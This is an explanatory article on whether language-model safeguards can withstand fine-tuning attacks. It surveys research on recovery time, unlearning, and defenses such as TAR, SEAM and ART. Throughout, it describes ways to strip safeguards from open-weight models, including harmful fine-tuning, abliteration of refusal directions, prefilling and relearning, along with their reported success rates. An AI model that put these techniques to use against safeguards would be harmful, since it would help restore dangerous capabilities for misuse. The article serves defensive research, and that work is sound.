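# Whether Durable Defense Against Fine-Tuning Attacks Is Possible

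## Fine-tuning attacks and what a durable defense would have to do

In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains a finished language model further to remove its safeguards or restore a capability that its developer took out. A safeguard is anything a developer trains or builds into a model to stop harmful use, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests or a deliberate gap in what the model can output about dangerous pathogens. Fine-tuning attacks cost little to run and work on most models that people can download.

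Researchers have proposed many defenses against fine-tuning attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues built one called TAR, described in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and remarked that some people in the field thought the problem intractable. Whether it is depends a good deal on what a defense has to achieve, and "durable" can mean very different requirements.

### Weights, training steps and refusals

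A language model is a program that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probabilities depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), which are billions of numbers that the program combines with the input. Training is the search for good values of these numbers. The developer picks a loss, a quantity that is high when the model gives low probability to the desired text. A computer then works out the gradient, which shows for every weight how a small change would affect the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. One such shift is a gradient step. The learning rate sets its size. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, a plain gradient step is

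θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

In practice, developers compute each gradient on a small batch of examples and call one pass through the whole dataset an epoch. The rule for turning gradients into steps is called the optimizer, and developers tend to use a more elaborate one than the rule above.

A toy model with a single weight a shows how much depends on the learning rate. Suppose the loss is ½(a − 1)², which is lowest at a = 1, and training starts at a = 0, where the loss is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, and the loss falls below 0.05 after 11 steps. With a rate of 0.5 this takes two steps, and with a rate of 1 it takes one. Above 2, each step overshoots and lands farther from 1 than it started, so the loss grows without limit. Real models have no such simple formula, but they also train slowly when the rate is too small and are ruined when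 it is too large.

Pre-training comes first and costs by far the most. It runs over trillions of tokens of text and gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from weights that already work and needs only a small dataset chosen for some purpose. For instance, a company might fine-tune a model on its own support tickets.

Refusals also come from fine-tuning. After pre-training alone, a model continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to decline a request for help with a crime. Developers train it to refuse mainly in two ways. In instruction tuning, they train it on requests paired with good replies, and the good reply to a harmful request is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Both methods adjust the model's weights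 by gradient steps, and anyone who later trains the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers can adjust them the same way.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training. The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose developers had put great effort into making them refuse harmful requests. Each fine-tuned model was tested on 330 different harmful requests from eleven categories of prohibited use. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate was the share that received a 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% in five gradient steps, and to about 80% when the training set grew to 50 or 100 examples.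 Fine-tuning can also raise the rate unintentionally. One epoch on Alpaca, an ordinary dataset of instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8%.

Both models are now outdated, but the weakness remains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning still undoes the best safety training and the best unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model) within dozens of steps. Developers of specialized defenses often claim resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but the best result Casper and colleagues know of from independent testing is resistance to several hundred steps.

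### Open weights and hosted fine-tuning

The two models in the 2023 experiment also represent two kinds of access. Llama-2-7b-Chat is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, run the model and alter it. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads a dataset, the developer trains the model on its own servers, and the customer can use the result but never holds the weights. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, Qi and colleagues could control only one training setting, the number of epochs.

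A developer who keeps the weights can screen the uploaded data, mix in safety examples, test the result before serving it, and close an account. It can also withdraw a model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that outside evaluators found excessively sycophantic, and then went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count. Copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation even if the developer later discovers a problem, and nobody can monitor their use centrally. The developer can ship filters with the model to block harmful inputs or outputs, but a hostile user can run the model without them.

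After an open-weight release, therefore, the developer's only remaining protection is what is built into the weights. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives changes to the model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer). Mazeika (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a talk on TAR, recalled that people stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 within about a week of its release, although those safeguards had held up fairly well against hostile prompts. He also made the case for releasing weights anyway, since open models spread the benefits of AI and make much safety research possible.

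### What counts as a successful attack

It is easy to train a model to stop refusing, but careless training also damages the abilities that made the model worth attacking. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability. The paper tracks two losses. Harmful loss is the model's average loss on harmful requests paired with answers that fulfill them, and it falls as the model becomes more likely to output such answers. Capability loss is the same quantity for ordinary tasks. The attacker wants both low harmful loss and no rise in capability loss, so a defender can succeed by preventing either one. Some defenses try to keep harmful loss high. Others try to link the two losses, so that an attack that lowers harmful loss ruins the model.

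Zloczower and colleagues ran 72 attacks on defended models, and every model ended up more harmful than it was at release. In several runs, though, harmfulness rose only as general capability fell. Those runs are partial successes for the defense, and a measure that counted only refusals would have missed them.

Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse, had already run into the same problem. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) showed that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates elicit vague or useless text, and that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to lower the model's capability as well. It proposed the StrongREJECT score, which measures willingness and capability together. A language model records whether each answer is a refusal and rates how convincing and how specific it is from 1 to 5, following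 instructions reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). Harmfulness scores of this kind suit safeguards that consist of refusals, but they reflect the grader's errors, and a grader without expert knowledge may well mistake confident nonsense for dangerous help.

When a safeguard relies on a model lacking dangerous knowledge, researchers usually test it with WMDP-Bio, the biosecurity part of a test introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The first version of the full test had 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. Because a test containing real weapons knowledge would itself be hazardous, Li, Pan and colleagues asked about related knowledge, such as precursors to or components of the dangerous kind, and removed sensitive and export-controlled material. At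 least two experts from different organizations checked every question.

Low scores are more informative than high ones. A model near 25% probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with a weapon. A model at 65% has the relevant knowledge, but Li and colleagues are explicit that it may still be unable to combine it into a working plan. A fine-tuning run that lifts an unlearned model from 25% to 60% has therefore defeated the safeguard, but the test doesn't measure how much closer the run has brought anyone to a weapon.

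### Recovery time, and why the minimum counts

With a measure of harm in place, durability can have an exact meaning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, begin with one fully specified attack A, meaning a choice of training data, of the weights to train, of an optimizer and of a rule for step sizes. Starting from the released weights θ, they define the recovery time as the first step at which harmful loss falls to a threshold ε or below:

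τ(θ; A) = min { t : Lₕ(θₜ) ≤ ε }

Here Lₕ is the harmful loss, averaged over any randomness in the attack, and τ is infinite if the loss never reaches the threshold. In the toy model above, with a threshold of 0.05, the recovery time is 11 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and one step at a learning rate of 1. The released weights are the same in both cases, so recovery time depends on the attack as well as the model.

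To get a property of the model alone, they take the smallest recovery time over a whole family 𝔄 of attacks:

τ(θ; 𝔄) = min { τ(θ; A) : A in 𝔄 }

This is the robust recovery time. An attack counts as a success only if it leaves the model's general capability within some tolerance, for the reasons given above.

Taking the minimum over attacks may seem harsh, but it avoids a problem with the average. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two developers each release a defended model, and three attacks exist.

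| | Model P: steps to recover | Model Q: steps to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 5,000 | 600 |
| Attack 2 | 4,000 | 700 |
| Attack 3 | 30 | 500 |
| Average | 3,010 | 600 |
| Minimum | 30 | 500 |

Q is much better defended than P, even though P is five times as resistant on average. An attacker who wants P's capabilities will use attack 3, which takes 30 steps, rather than attack 1, which takes 5,000.

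An attacker who does not know in advance which attack is fast can run all three side by side, one step of each in turn, and stop when one succeeds. On P, this takes 90 steps in total. With n candidate attacks, the total is at most n times the number of steps the fastest one needs. The attacker's uncertainty still helps the defender somewhat when there are thousands of candidates. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, Apple, 2026) accounts for this by counting the search for good settings, including all failed trials, as part of the attack. It also points out that one successful attacker can give the recovered model to everybody else, who then don't need to run the attack themselves.

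Real measurements show the gap between average and minimum. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, attacked a TAR-protected model at several learning rates. At the lowest, 510 steps raised its WMDP-Bio accuracy only from 29% to about 31%, which looks like excellent resistance. At ten times that rate, accuracy reached about 64% after an average of 66 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues had trained TAR to do well on average over a set of simulated attacks and summarized its resistance as an average over up to 26 test attacks. They varied the attacks widely, and the average is a fair way to compare methods during development, but it is a misleading estimate of the effort a determined attacker would need.

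Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, where the worry is that ordinary customers will damage safeguards by accident, from a security regime, where attackers are motivated. A customer fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset isn't looking for the fastest way to break safeguards, so the recovery time of a typical run may be the right measure in the safety regime. The dispute over durable defenses concerns the security regime.

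Because the robust recovery time is a minimum over attacks, experiments can only lower the estimate of it. An attack that succeeds in 400 steps shows that the robust recovery time is at most 400, but if the attack fails, an untried one might still succeed in 10. Evidence of resistance is therefore provisional unless it comes with a proof that covers untried attacks. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues call a bound with such a proof a certificate and require it to hold for every attack in the stated family.

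### Durable against which budget?

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an early attempt to formalize the problem, distinguished two strengths of defense. Under strong resistance, the model never passes a set level of harmfulness, however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance, it passes that level only after a minimum number of training steps, which the defender tries to push beyond the attacker's budget. Defenses in the current literature aim for weak resistance, even when the papers' titles sound more ambitious. For example, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) says that its defense slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

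Resistance alone is also too easy to achieve. Tamirisa and colleagues observe that overwriting the weights with noise would make a model very hard to misuse, but the model would also be useless. The 2024 framework therefore requires the defended model to perform about as well as the original on harmless tasks. It also requires protection to extend to harmful data the defender never saw, since an attacker is unlikely to use the defender's own examples. An optional condition is that harmless fine-tuning should remain possible, partly because people with no bad intentions will work on removing a defense that gets in the way of ordinary customization.

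Steps are a poor unit for the budget because the computation in each one depends on the size of the model and of the batch, and most steps take very little. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defense that multiplies recovery time by a hundred can therefore still leave the attack within reach of a hobbyist. The recovery cost, which is the computing time, data, skill and money an attacker spends, is a better quantity to minimize over attacks. Sakamoto and colleagues measure it in hours of processor time. Obtaining good training data might be a more serious obstacle, but according to Casper and colleagues nobody yet knows how serious.

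However it is measured, the cost of an attack has a ceiling, because an attacker with enough money can ignore the released weights and pre-train a comparable model from scratch without safeguards. The attacker can also use distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the released model's outputs and then fine-tuning the copy, which has none of the original's protective structure. Distillation requires only outputs, which any useful model must produce. Sakamoto and colleagues put the costs of the two methods at the same order of magnitude and conclude that no defense can withstand an attacker who can pay that much. The theoretical papers and the proposals for defenses exclude such attackers from the start. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an adversary who will not spend a significant fraction of the computing power used in pre-training. The 2024 framework leaves stronger attackers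 to compute governance, meaning control over who can get large amounts of computing power.

A defense is durable relative to a budget B if every attack that produces a harmful and still capable model costs more than B. This includes attacks by adaptive attackers, who know how the defense works and design their attacks around it. B has to be lower than the price of training or distilling a comparable model. For a large model, that price is far higher than the tens of dollars an attack may cost today. A defense could therefore be very valuable if it raised the cost of an attack well above today's level, even if that cost stayed far below the price of a comparable model.

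The ceiling also explains why people who make sweeping claims about durable defense so often talk past each other. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The ceiling alone makes that true, but it doesn't imply that a small amount of fine-tuning and data will always be enough, which is the claim that would rule out durable defense.

### The argument from asymmetry

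The argument for the stronger claim rests on the unequal positions of attacker and defender. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the defender acts once, before release, while the attacker controls every later update and decides when to stop. The argument has three premises.

1. **Retention.** Dangerous knowledge stays in the weights after a developer has added safeguards, and further training can re-expose it cheaply.
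2. **Free choice.** The attacker picks the data, the objective, the optimizer and the length of training after seeing the released model.
3. **Coverage.** The defender commits once and must have prepared for every attack.

Therefore, no defense is durable: for any model that a developer releases, some attack within a modest budget recovers a harmful and capable version.

Each premise has evidence behind it. The speed of recovery in experiments like those of Qi and colleagues supports retention, though retention fits less well where developers kept dangerous text out of the training data from the start (data filtering). Free choice is almost true by definition for anyone who holds the weights. On coverage, Zloczower and colleagues examined fifteen recent defenses and found that each was built around a limited model of the attacker, such as a short simulated attack. Li, Wang and colleagues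 (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, likewise found that existing methods overfit to the attack settings their designers optimized against.

The conclusion still does not follow, because free choice and coverage establish only that the attacker gets the minimum over all attacks and that the defender cannot respond. They don't establish how large that minimum is. If the invented table also included a model R, on which the three attacks took 40,000, 55,000 and 38,000 steps, R's attacker would move last, see everything and choose freely, but the best available attack would still take 38,000 steps. Moving last therefore helps the attacker a lot only when at least one attack takes few steps, as on model P.

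Cryptography offers a real example of durable defense. The designer of a cipher publishes it once. Attackers can then study it for as long as they like and try any method, yet a good cipher remains impractical to break. Designers assume that the enemy knows the system (Kerckhoffs's principle), and Sakamoto and colleagues adopt the same assumption. Designers also look for a structure that makes all attacks impractical, rather than preparing for each attack separately. But a cipher protects a message from people who lack the key, whereas an open-weight model has to work for everyone who downloads it, including attackers. This gives attackers far more to start from, which is a reason to expect that robust protection will be harder to find for open-weight models, though it does not show that none exists.

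Perhaps the retention premise can close the gap, since it says that re-exposure is cheap. That depends on how widely one reads it. If it covers only models with the usual kinds of safeguards, it is well supported and says nothing about a model whose weights the developer has altered in order to make training slow. If it covers every model that anyone could release, however altered, then it already contains the conclusion, and experiments on a few dozen existing defenses cannot establish it. The argument needs the wider claim, and it is better to state it openly as a premise of its own:

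4. **No general slowdown.** No change to the weights that leaves the model useful makes every attack expensive.

This addition makes the argument valid. Whatever the developer releases, there is an attack that needs few resources. Free choice lets the attacker use it, and coverage rules out a later repair. The argument clearly depends mostly on the fourth premise, and retention is now mainly a reason to believe that premise.

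It is not obvious whether to believe this, because changes that leave a model's outputs alone can greatly alter its training. In the one-weight model, the defender can replace the weight a with b/10, where the attacker trains b and the division by 10 is a fixed part of the program. At release b is 0, so a is still 0 and the model's outputs are unchanged. But each gradient step now moves a only a hundredth as far, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the recovery time rises from 11 steps to 1,151. An attacker who notices the division can raise the learning rate a hundredfold, which brings the recovery time back to 11 steps.

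The fourth premise raises the question of whether every slowdown has a similarly easy remedy. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of slowdowns, an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training, though the model grows in proportion to the number of altered layers. Their theorem covers methods that control how quickly training converges, and they say future defenses will have to work some other way. Sakamoto and colleagues attempt such a defense by rebuilding parts of the model so that training takes much more memory while ordinary use stays practical. They express the intended gain as a locking factor, the ratio of the resources needed to adapt the locked model to those needed to adapt the original. None of the attacks they tried made adaptation easy again, but they chose those attacks themselves, and an attack they didn't try may require fewer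 resources.

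## Does dangerous knowledge stay in the weights?

The retention premise is that dangerous knowledge survives safeguards and that re-exposing it takes little effort. Whether the knowledge survives depends on what the safeguard changed. It may have changed only the model's disposition to refuse, so that the model could answer competently but refuses. It may have blocked access to the knowledge, so that the model answers incorrectly even though its weights still encode the right answer. Or it may have removed the knowledge from the weights.

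Ordinary test questions can't distinguish blocked access from missing knowledge, since a model scores near chance in both cases. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference by asking what would have happened if a fact had been otherwise. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose the training data had said 1949. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should look the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. With Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

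I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I denotes mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Calculating mutual information over billions of weights is impractical, so researchers use attacks that supply none of the missing facts. If such an attack brings out the right answers, they must have come from the weights. In idealized form, the three cases look like this:

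| What the safeguard changed | Direct question | Question with refusals suppressed | Question after training on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to refuse | Refusal | Right answer | Right answer |
| Access | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Right answer |
| Knowledge | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |

Some methods presented as unlearning cannot belong in the last row because they leave the knowledge in the weights. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, describes a family of methods that only alter the input, the internal activations or the output while the model runs. These methods preserve general ability well, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can skip the added step.

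### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

Methods that do change the weights may still change the model very little. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models whose abilities they knew exactly. They compiled a program directly into the weights of some models and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

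In one task, the researchers took a model that could count how often one symbol occurred in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different symbol. In the fine-tuning data, the new symbol's count always exceeded the old symbol's by a fixed number q, so a model could get every training example right by counting the old symbol and adding q, without learning to count the new one. If f is the original ability and g is the small adjustment, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)). Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper.

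They found that fine-tuning usually produced wrappers of this kind and rarely altered the ability underneath. The wrappers often occupied only a few weights or neurons, and deleting those restored the original behavior. A simple classifier could still recover the old answer from the model's internal activations. Further training on a subset of the original data also revived the old ability within a few gradient steps. They saw a similar revival in language models trained on simple children's stories.

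If refusal training works the same way, it adds a wrapper around an intact ability to answer, which would explain why Qi and colleagues needed so few examples to remove the refusals. The experiments, though, used toy models and mild fine-tuning, with learning rates ten to a thousand times lower than in pre-training. They suggest that mild fine-tuning hides abilities rather than removing them, but they don't show what a more aggressive procedure could do.

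### Recovering facts the attacker never supplied

Unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge from a model's weights, whereas refusal training only teaches the model to withhold it. A natural test is to retrain an unlearned model on the material it was meant to forget and see how quickly its accuracy returns. The result is ambiguous because retraining may have taught the model the facts again, and nobody knows how many steps a model that had never learned them would need.

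Deeb and Roger avoid the ambiguity by splitting the forgotten facts at random into two sets. The attacker trains the unlearned model on one set, and the experimenters test it on the other. The facts have to be independent, so learning the year of one historical event, for example, should not reveal the year of another. If accuracy on the second set rises, the training must have undone a suppression that covered both sets, because it cannot have supplied those answers.

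The main experiments used Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The facts came from three collections that the model had learned in pre-training: dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and a version of the WMDP questions with overlaps removed. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods. The first raises the loss on unwanted text while lowering it on text worth keeping. The second trains the model on wrong answers. The third, RMU, comes from Li, Pan and colleagues' work on WMDP and disrupts the model's internal activations when a dangerous topic comes up. For each method, they considered versions that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%.

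The recovery rate is accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for all three methods. Guessing, which earns 25%, inflates this figure somewhat. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would correspond to about 53%, which is still roughly four fifths of the original's margin above guessing. Stronger unlearning did not help much either. In one series with RMU, Deeb and Roger strengthened the unlearning until accuracy on material the model was meant to keep had fallen to 25%, and retraining still brought back much of the accuracy on the forgotten dates.

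The researchers also checked the test on a model that they knew still contained the supposedly unlearned information. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the birthdays fell to 35% after unlearning, and retraining on some of them raised it to 83% on the rest. A model that had not previously been trained on the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining.

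In one exception, the model had learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning, and two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Guessing alone would score at least 25% on this measure, so very little came back. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to reverse. TOFU, a popular benchmark, consists of facts about fictional authors that a model must first learn by fine-tuning, so success on it may be weak evidence that a method can remove biology knowledge a model absorbed over trillions of tokens.

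*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares unlearning with refusal training, using three versions of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model that scores 64.4% on WMDP-Bio without protection. Two versions were trained with unlearning methods, one with RMU and the other with NPO, which trains a model away from unwanted answers. The third was trained with DPO, a common way to train refusals, on questions about the same hazardous topics. The model's answer was whichever of the four options it gave the highest probability, so refusing to answer in words could not by itself lower the score.

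| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy with the safeguard | After training on 10 harmless examples | After editing activations, with no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| DPO (refusals) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% |

The ten harmless examples had no overlap with the hazardous knowledge, and training on them reduced general ability by less than two percentage points. With 1,000 such examples, all three models fully recovered the knowledge. By this test, unlearning hid the knowledge about as shallowly as refusal training did. RMU had looked more thorough because attempts to read answers from its intermediate activations stayed near chance, yet it was the easiest of the three to undo. Failing to find knowledge by inspection is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

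Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether unlearned models could write out answers after retraining. They removed the answer options from 70 WMDP questions and retrained the models on general public information about related topics, after checking that it contained no answer to any test question. GPT-4 scored the quality and relevance of the replies from 1 to 10. For a model unlearned by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on unwanted text, the average score went from 1.27 to 6.2 after retraining, close to the level before unlearning. These scores do not establish that the content would work in a laboratory.

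Hu and colleagues also found cases in which forgotten material did not return. In a synthetic experiment, they made a model memorize lists of names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" often appeared together, unlearned the lists, and then retrained the model on text that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in each list, 17 steps of retraining brought "Mark" back in every trial, but when it had appeared only once, "Mark" never came back. Recovery also became harder the longer unlearning had run. After unlearning with RMU, they could restore multiple-choice accuracy but could not get the model to complete sentences with the forgotten content. Relearning may therefore recover well-connected knowledge far more easily than isolated details. WMDP accuracy doesn't measure how much an attacker needs those details.

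Newer studies mostly agree with the 2024 results. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that attacks that modify the weights often restore unlearned models to nearly their original accuracy, and that attacks aimed at biology can also bring back knowledge of computer security. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested attacks on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on the forgotten material rose by 27 percentage points for RMU and by 30 for an adaptive variant. Some other versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had severely damaged their general behavior.

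### Harmful answers without further training

Every relearning test involves some training, which may have supplied some of the knowledge the model shows afterward. Attacks that use no training avoid this problem. They also matter for defenses built specifically against fine-tuning, which may do nothing to stop an attacker who doesn't fine-tune.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two such defenses in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. One was a version of TAR that trains the model to keep refusing after simulated attacks. The other was SEAM, which arranges the weights so that training on harmful data damages the model's general ability. Kuo and colleagues used two known techniques. Abliteration finds a pattern in the model's activations that its refusals depend on and suppresses it, in this case by editing the weights directly, without gradient steps.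 Prefilling starts the model's reply with a few words of agreement and lets the model continue.

They ran these attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three sets of harmful requests. Another language model judged whether each reply was harmful. The table gives the share of harmful replies before and after abliteration.

| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
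| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

Prefilling alone had much less effect on this model, typically adding less than ten percentage points, but it was more effective on smaller models. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, abliteration alone reached 41% on BeaverTails, and abliteration combined with prefilling reached 80%.

The headline rates favor the attacker because they count a request as successful if any of 96 attack settings produced a harmful reply. Against SEAM, ten settings chosen in advance using separate requests did nearly as well, with rates of 70%, 96% and 93%. The figures for TAR are less certain because Kuo and colleagues report 33% for abliteration on HarmBench in one comparison and 77% in another that should measure the same thing, with a smaller discrepancy on AdvBench.

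TAR may also look strong because the model it produces is less capable. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the TAR model scored 47.4%, against 68.0% for the ordinary one. A model that has lost that much ability may produce fewer harmful replies because it produces fewer good replies of any kind. The ordinary model still scored 67.0% after abliteration, so the attack did little damage to its knowledge. This supports the attack's validity, since *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for tampering, found that some attacked models look harmful by the usual refusal measures although their abilities have collapsed.

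*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study of attacks that require no training, reached a similar conclusion with three other models: Qwen3.5-9B, a Llama-3.2-1B model with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into pre-training. Combining malicious system prompts with prefilling substantially raised harmful response rates, as did suppressing internal refusal signals.

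The model learns nothing new from these attacks, so any harmful content it produces must come from the weights. But the judge in Kuo and colleagues' study assessed only whether replies were harmful, not whether they were accurate, and a model can write an abusive message without specialist knowledge. The results are therefore very good evidence that the defenses failed to protect the model's disposition to refuse, but weaker evidence that technical knowledge remains. The last column of the table from Łucki and colleagues is better evidence of that, because it shows accuracy between 45% and 65% on WMDP-Bio after they edited the models' activations. Their edit used activations from the original model for comparison, which an attacker might not have, though they also developed a version that doesn't need them.

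Kuo and colleagues propose a countermeasure, Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART). It extends TAR's approach to abliteration by simulating the attack during training and adjusting the weights so that the edited model still fails to give harmful answers. On Gemma3-1B, a small model from Google, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration on BeaverTails from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM lowered the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR lowered it from 76% to 55%. ART on its own raised the model's refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%, but adding it to TAR reduced them from 13.5% to 5%.

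On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART alone cut abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning attacks succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. TAR and ART together did best overall, with success rates of 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning. Abliteration succeeded 83% of the time against TAR alone, compared with 26% in the earlier experiment on the same base model and benchmark, so the absolute rates depend heavily on the set-up. Still, a defense is not durable if an attack succeeds on two requests in three. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection will have to eliminate harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusals.

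### Unlearning that aims at deletion

Researchers struggle to study whether a developer can eliminate knowledge from a finished large language model, because the obvious comparison, an identical model trained without the dangerous data, is too expensive to train. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (*From Dormant to Deleted*, 2025) therefore used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch.

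The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, and chose 500 pictures of airplanes for it to forget. The pictures had to be atypical because a network recognizes typical airplanes whether or not it trained on those particular pictures, so its accuracy on them would not show whether it had forgotten them. A network trained from scratch without the 500 pictures classified slightly under half of them correctly, and this figure hardly changed when the researchers fine-tuned that network on the remaining pictures.

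Many unlearned networks started with about 50% accuracy on the forgotten pictures. When Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned them on only the remaining pictures, accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100%. The same attack did not work on the network trained without the forgotten pictures, which shows that their influence had remained in the unlearned networks' weights. Accuracy recovered somewhat less when the fine-tuning used new pictures instead of the original training set. Adding TAR as a second stage after unlearning gave no extra protection here.

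The methods that failed had generally left the weights close to their original values, measured by straight-line distance. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed methods that move the weights further. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the network by training it on the pictures it should keep. Another adds a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, and the pattern held for a second network and for other image collections. However, the methods that resisted relearning best also produced the least accurate networks on new pictures.

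Distance alone doesn't remove information. Multiplying the weights in one layer by ten and dividing those in the next by ten can move the weights a long way while leaving every output of a network unchanged. The distance in these experiments probably matters because noise and repair overwrite the old solution. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), which examines relearning in language models, warns that a model may resist an attacker who trains only on harmless data and still return most of the forgotten content to one who also has some of the forgotten data. In its tests, the FRP method allowed the least recovery in all eight effective variations of the attack, but those tests used TOFU, where the model had learned the facts through fine-tuning and they may have been easy to remove.

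Other attempts at deletion face the same tradeoff between removing dangerous knowledge and preserving the rest. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), a single setting controls how strongly the method discourages hiding knowledge instead of erasing it. At the lowest value, the model was highly vulnerable to relearning. Raising the setting tenfold or a hundredfold reduced the vulnerability, but at the hundredfold value the model began to lose accuracy on questions it was supposed to answer. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes repeatedly blending the trained weights with random ones. Enough blending returns the model to its untrained state and removes all its knowledge, so the method is useful only if some intermediate amount removes the dangerous knowledge and keeps the rest.

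### How far the premise holds

There is good evidence that knowledge a language model learned in pre-training stays in the weights after a developer covers it with refusals or the common unlearning methods. Held-out facts return after training on other facts, and much of the accuracy returns without any training. Casper and colleagues likewise write that knowledge is empirically difficult to remove or substantially modify once a model has internalized it.

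The experiments show that removing dangerous knowledge is difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible. The classifier that Siddiqui and colleagues retrained from scratch shows that a model's weights can work well without containing the unwanted information. But nobody has demonstrated a way to get such weights, with little compute, from a large language model that has already learned the material. Dangerous biology is also harder to remove than 500 listed pictures, because no clear line separates it from the rest of biology and no one can identify every document the model learned it from.

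A developer who believed they had found such a route would struggle to prove it, since failed attacks are only provisional evidence of deletion. Deeb and Roger note that their test could miss facts if a method had hidden each one in a different part of the network. The evidence will therefore tend to favor retention even if some future method achieves deletion, so the premise is best read as a finding about the methods people have tried so far.

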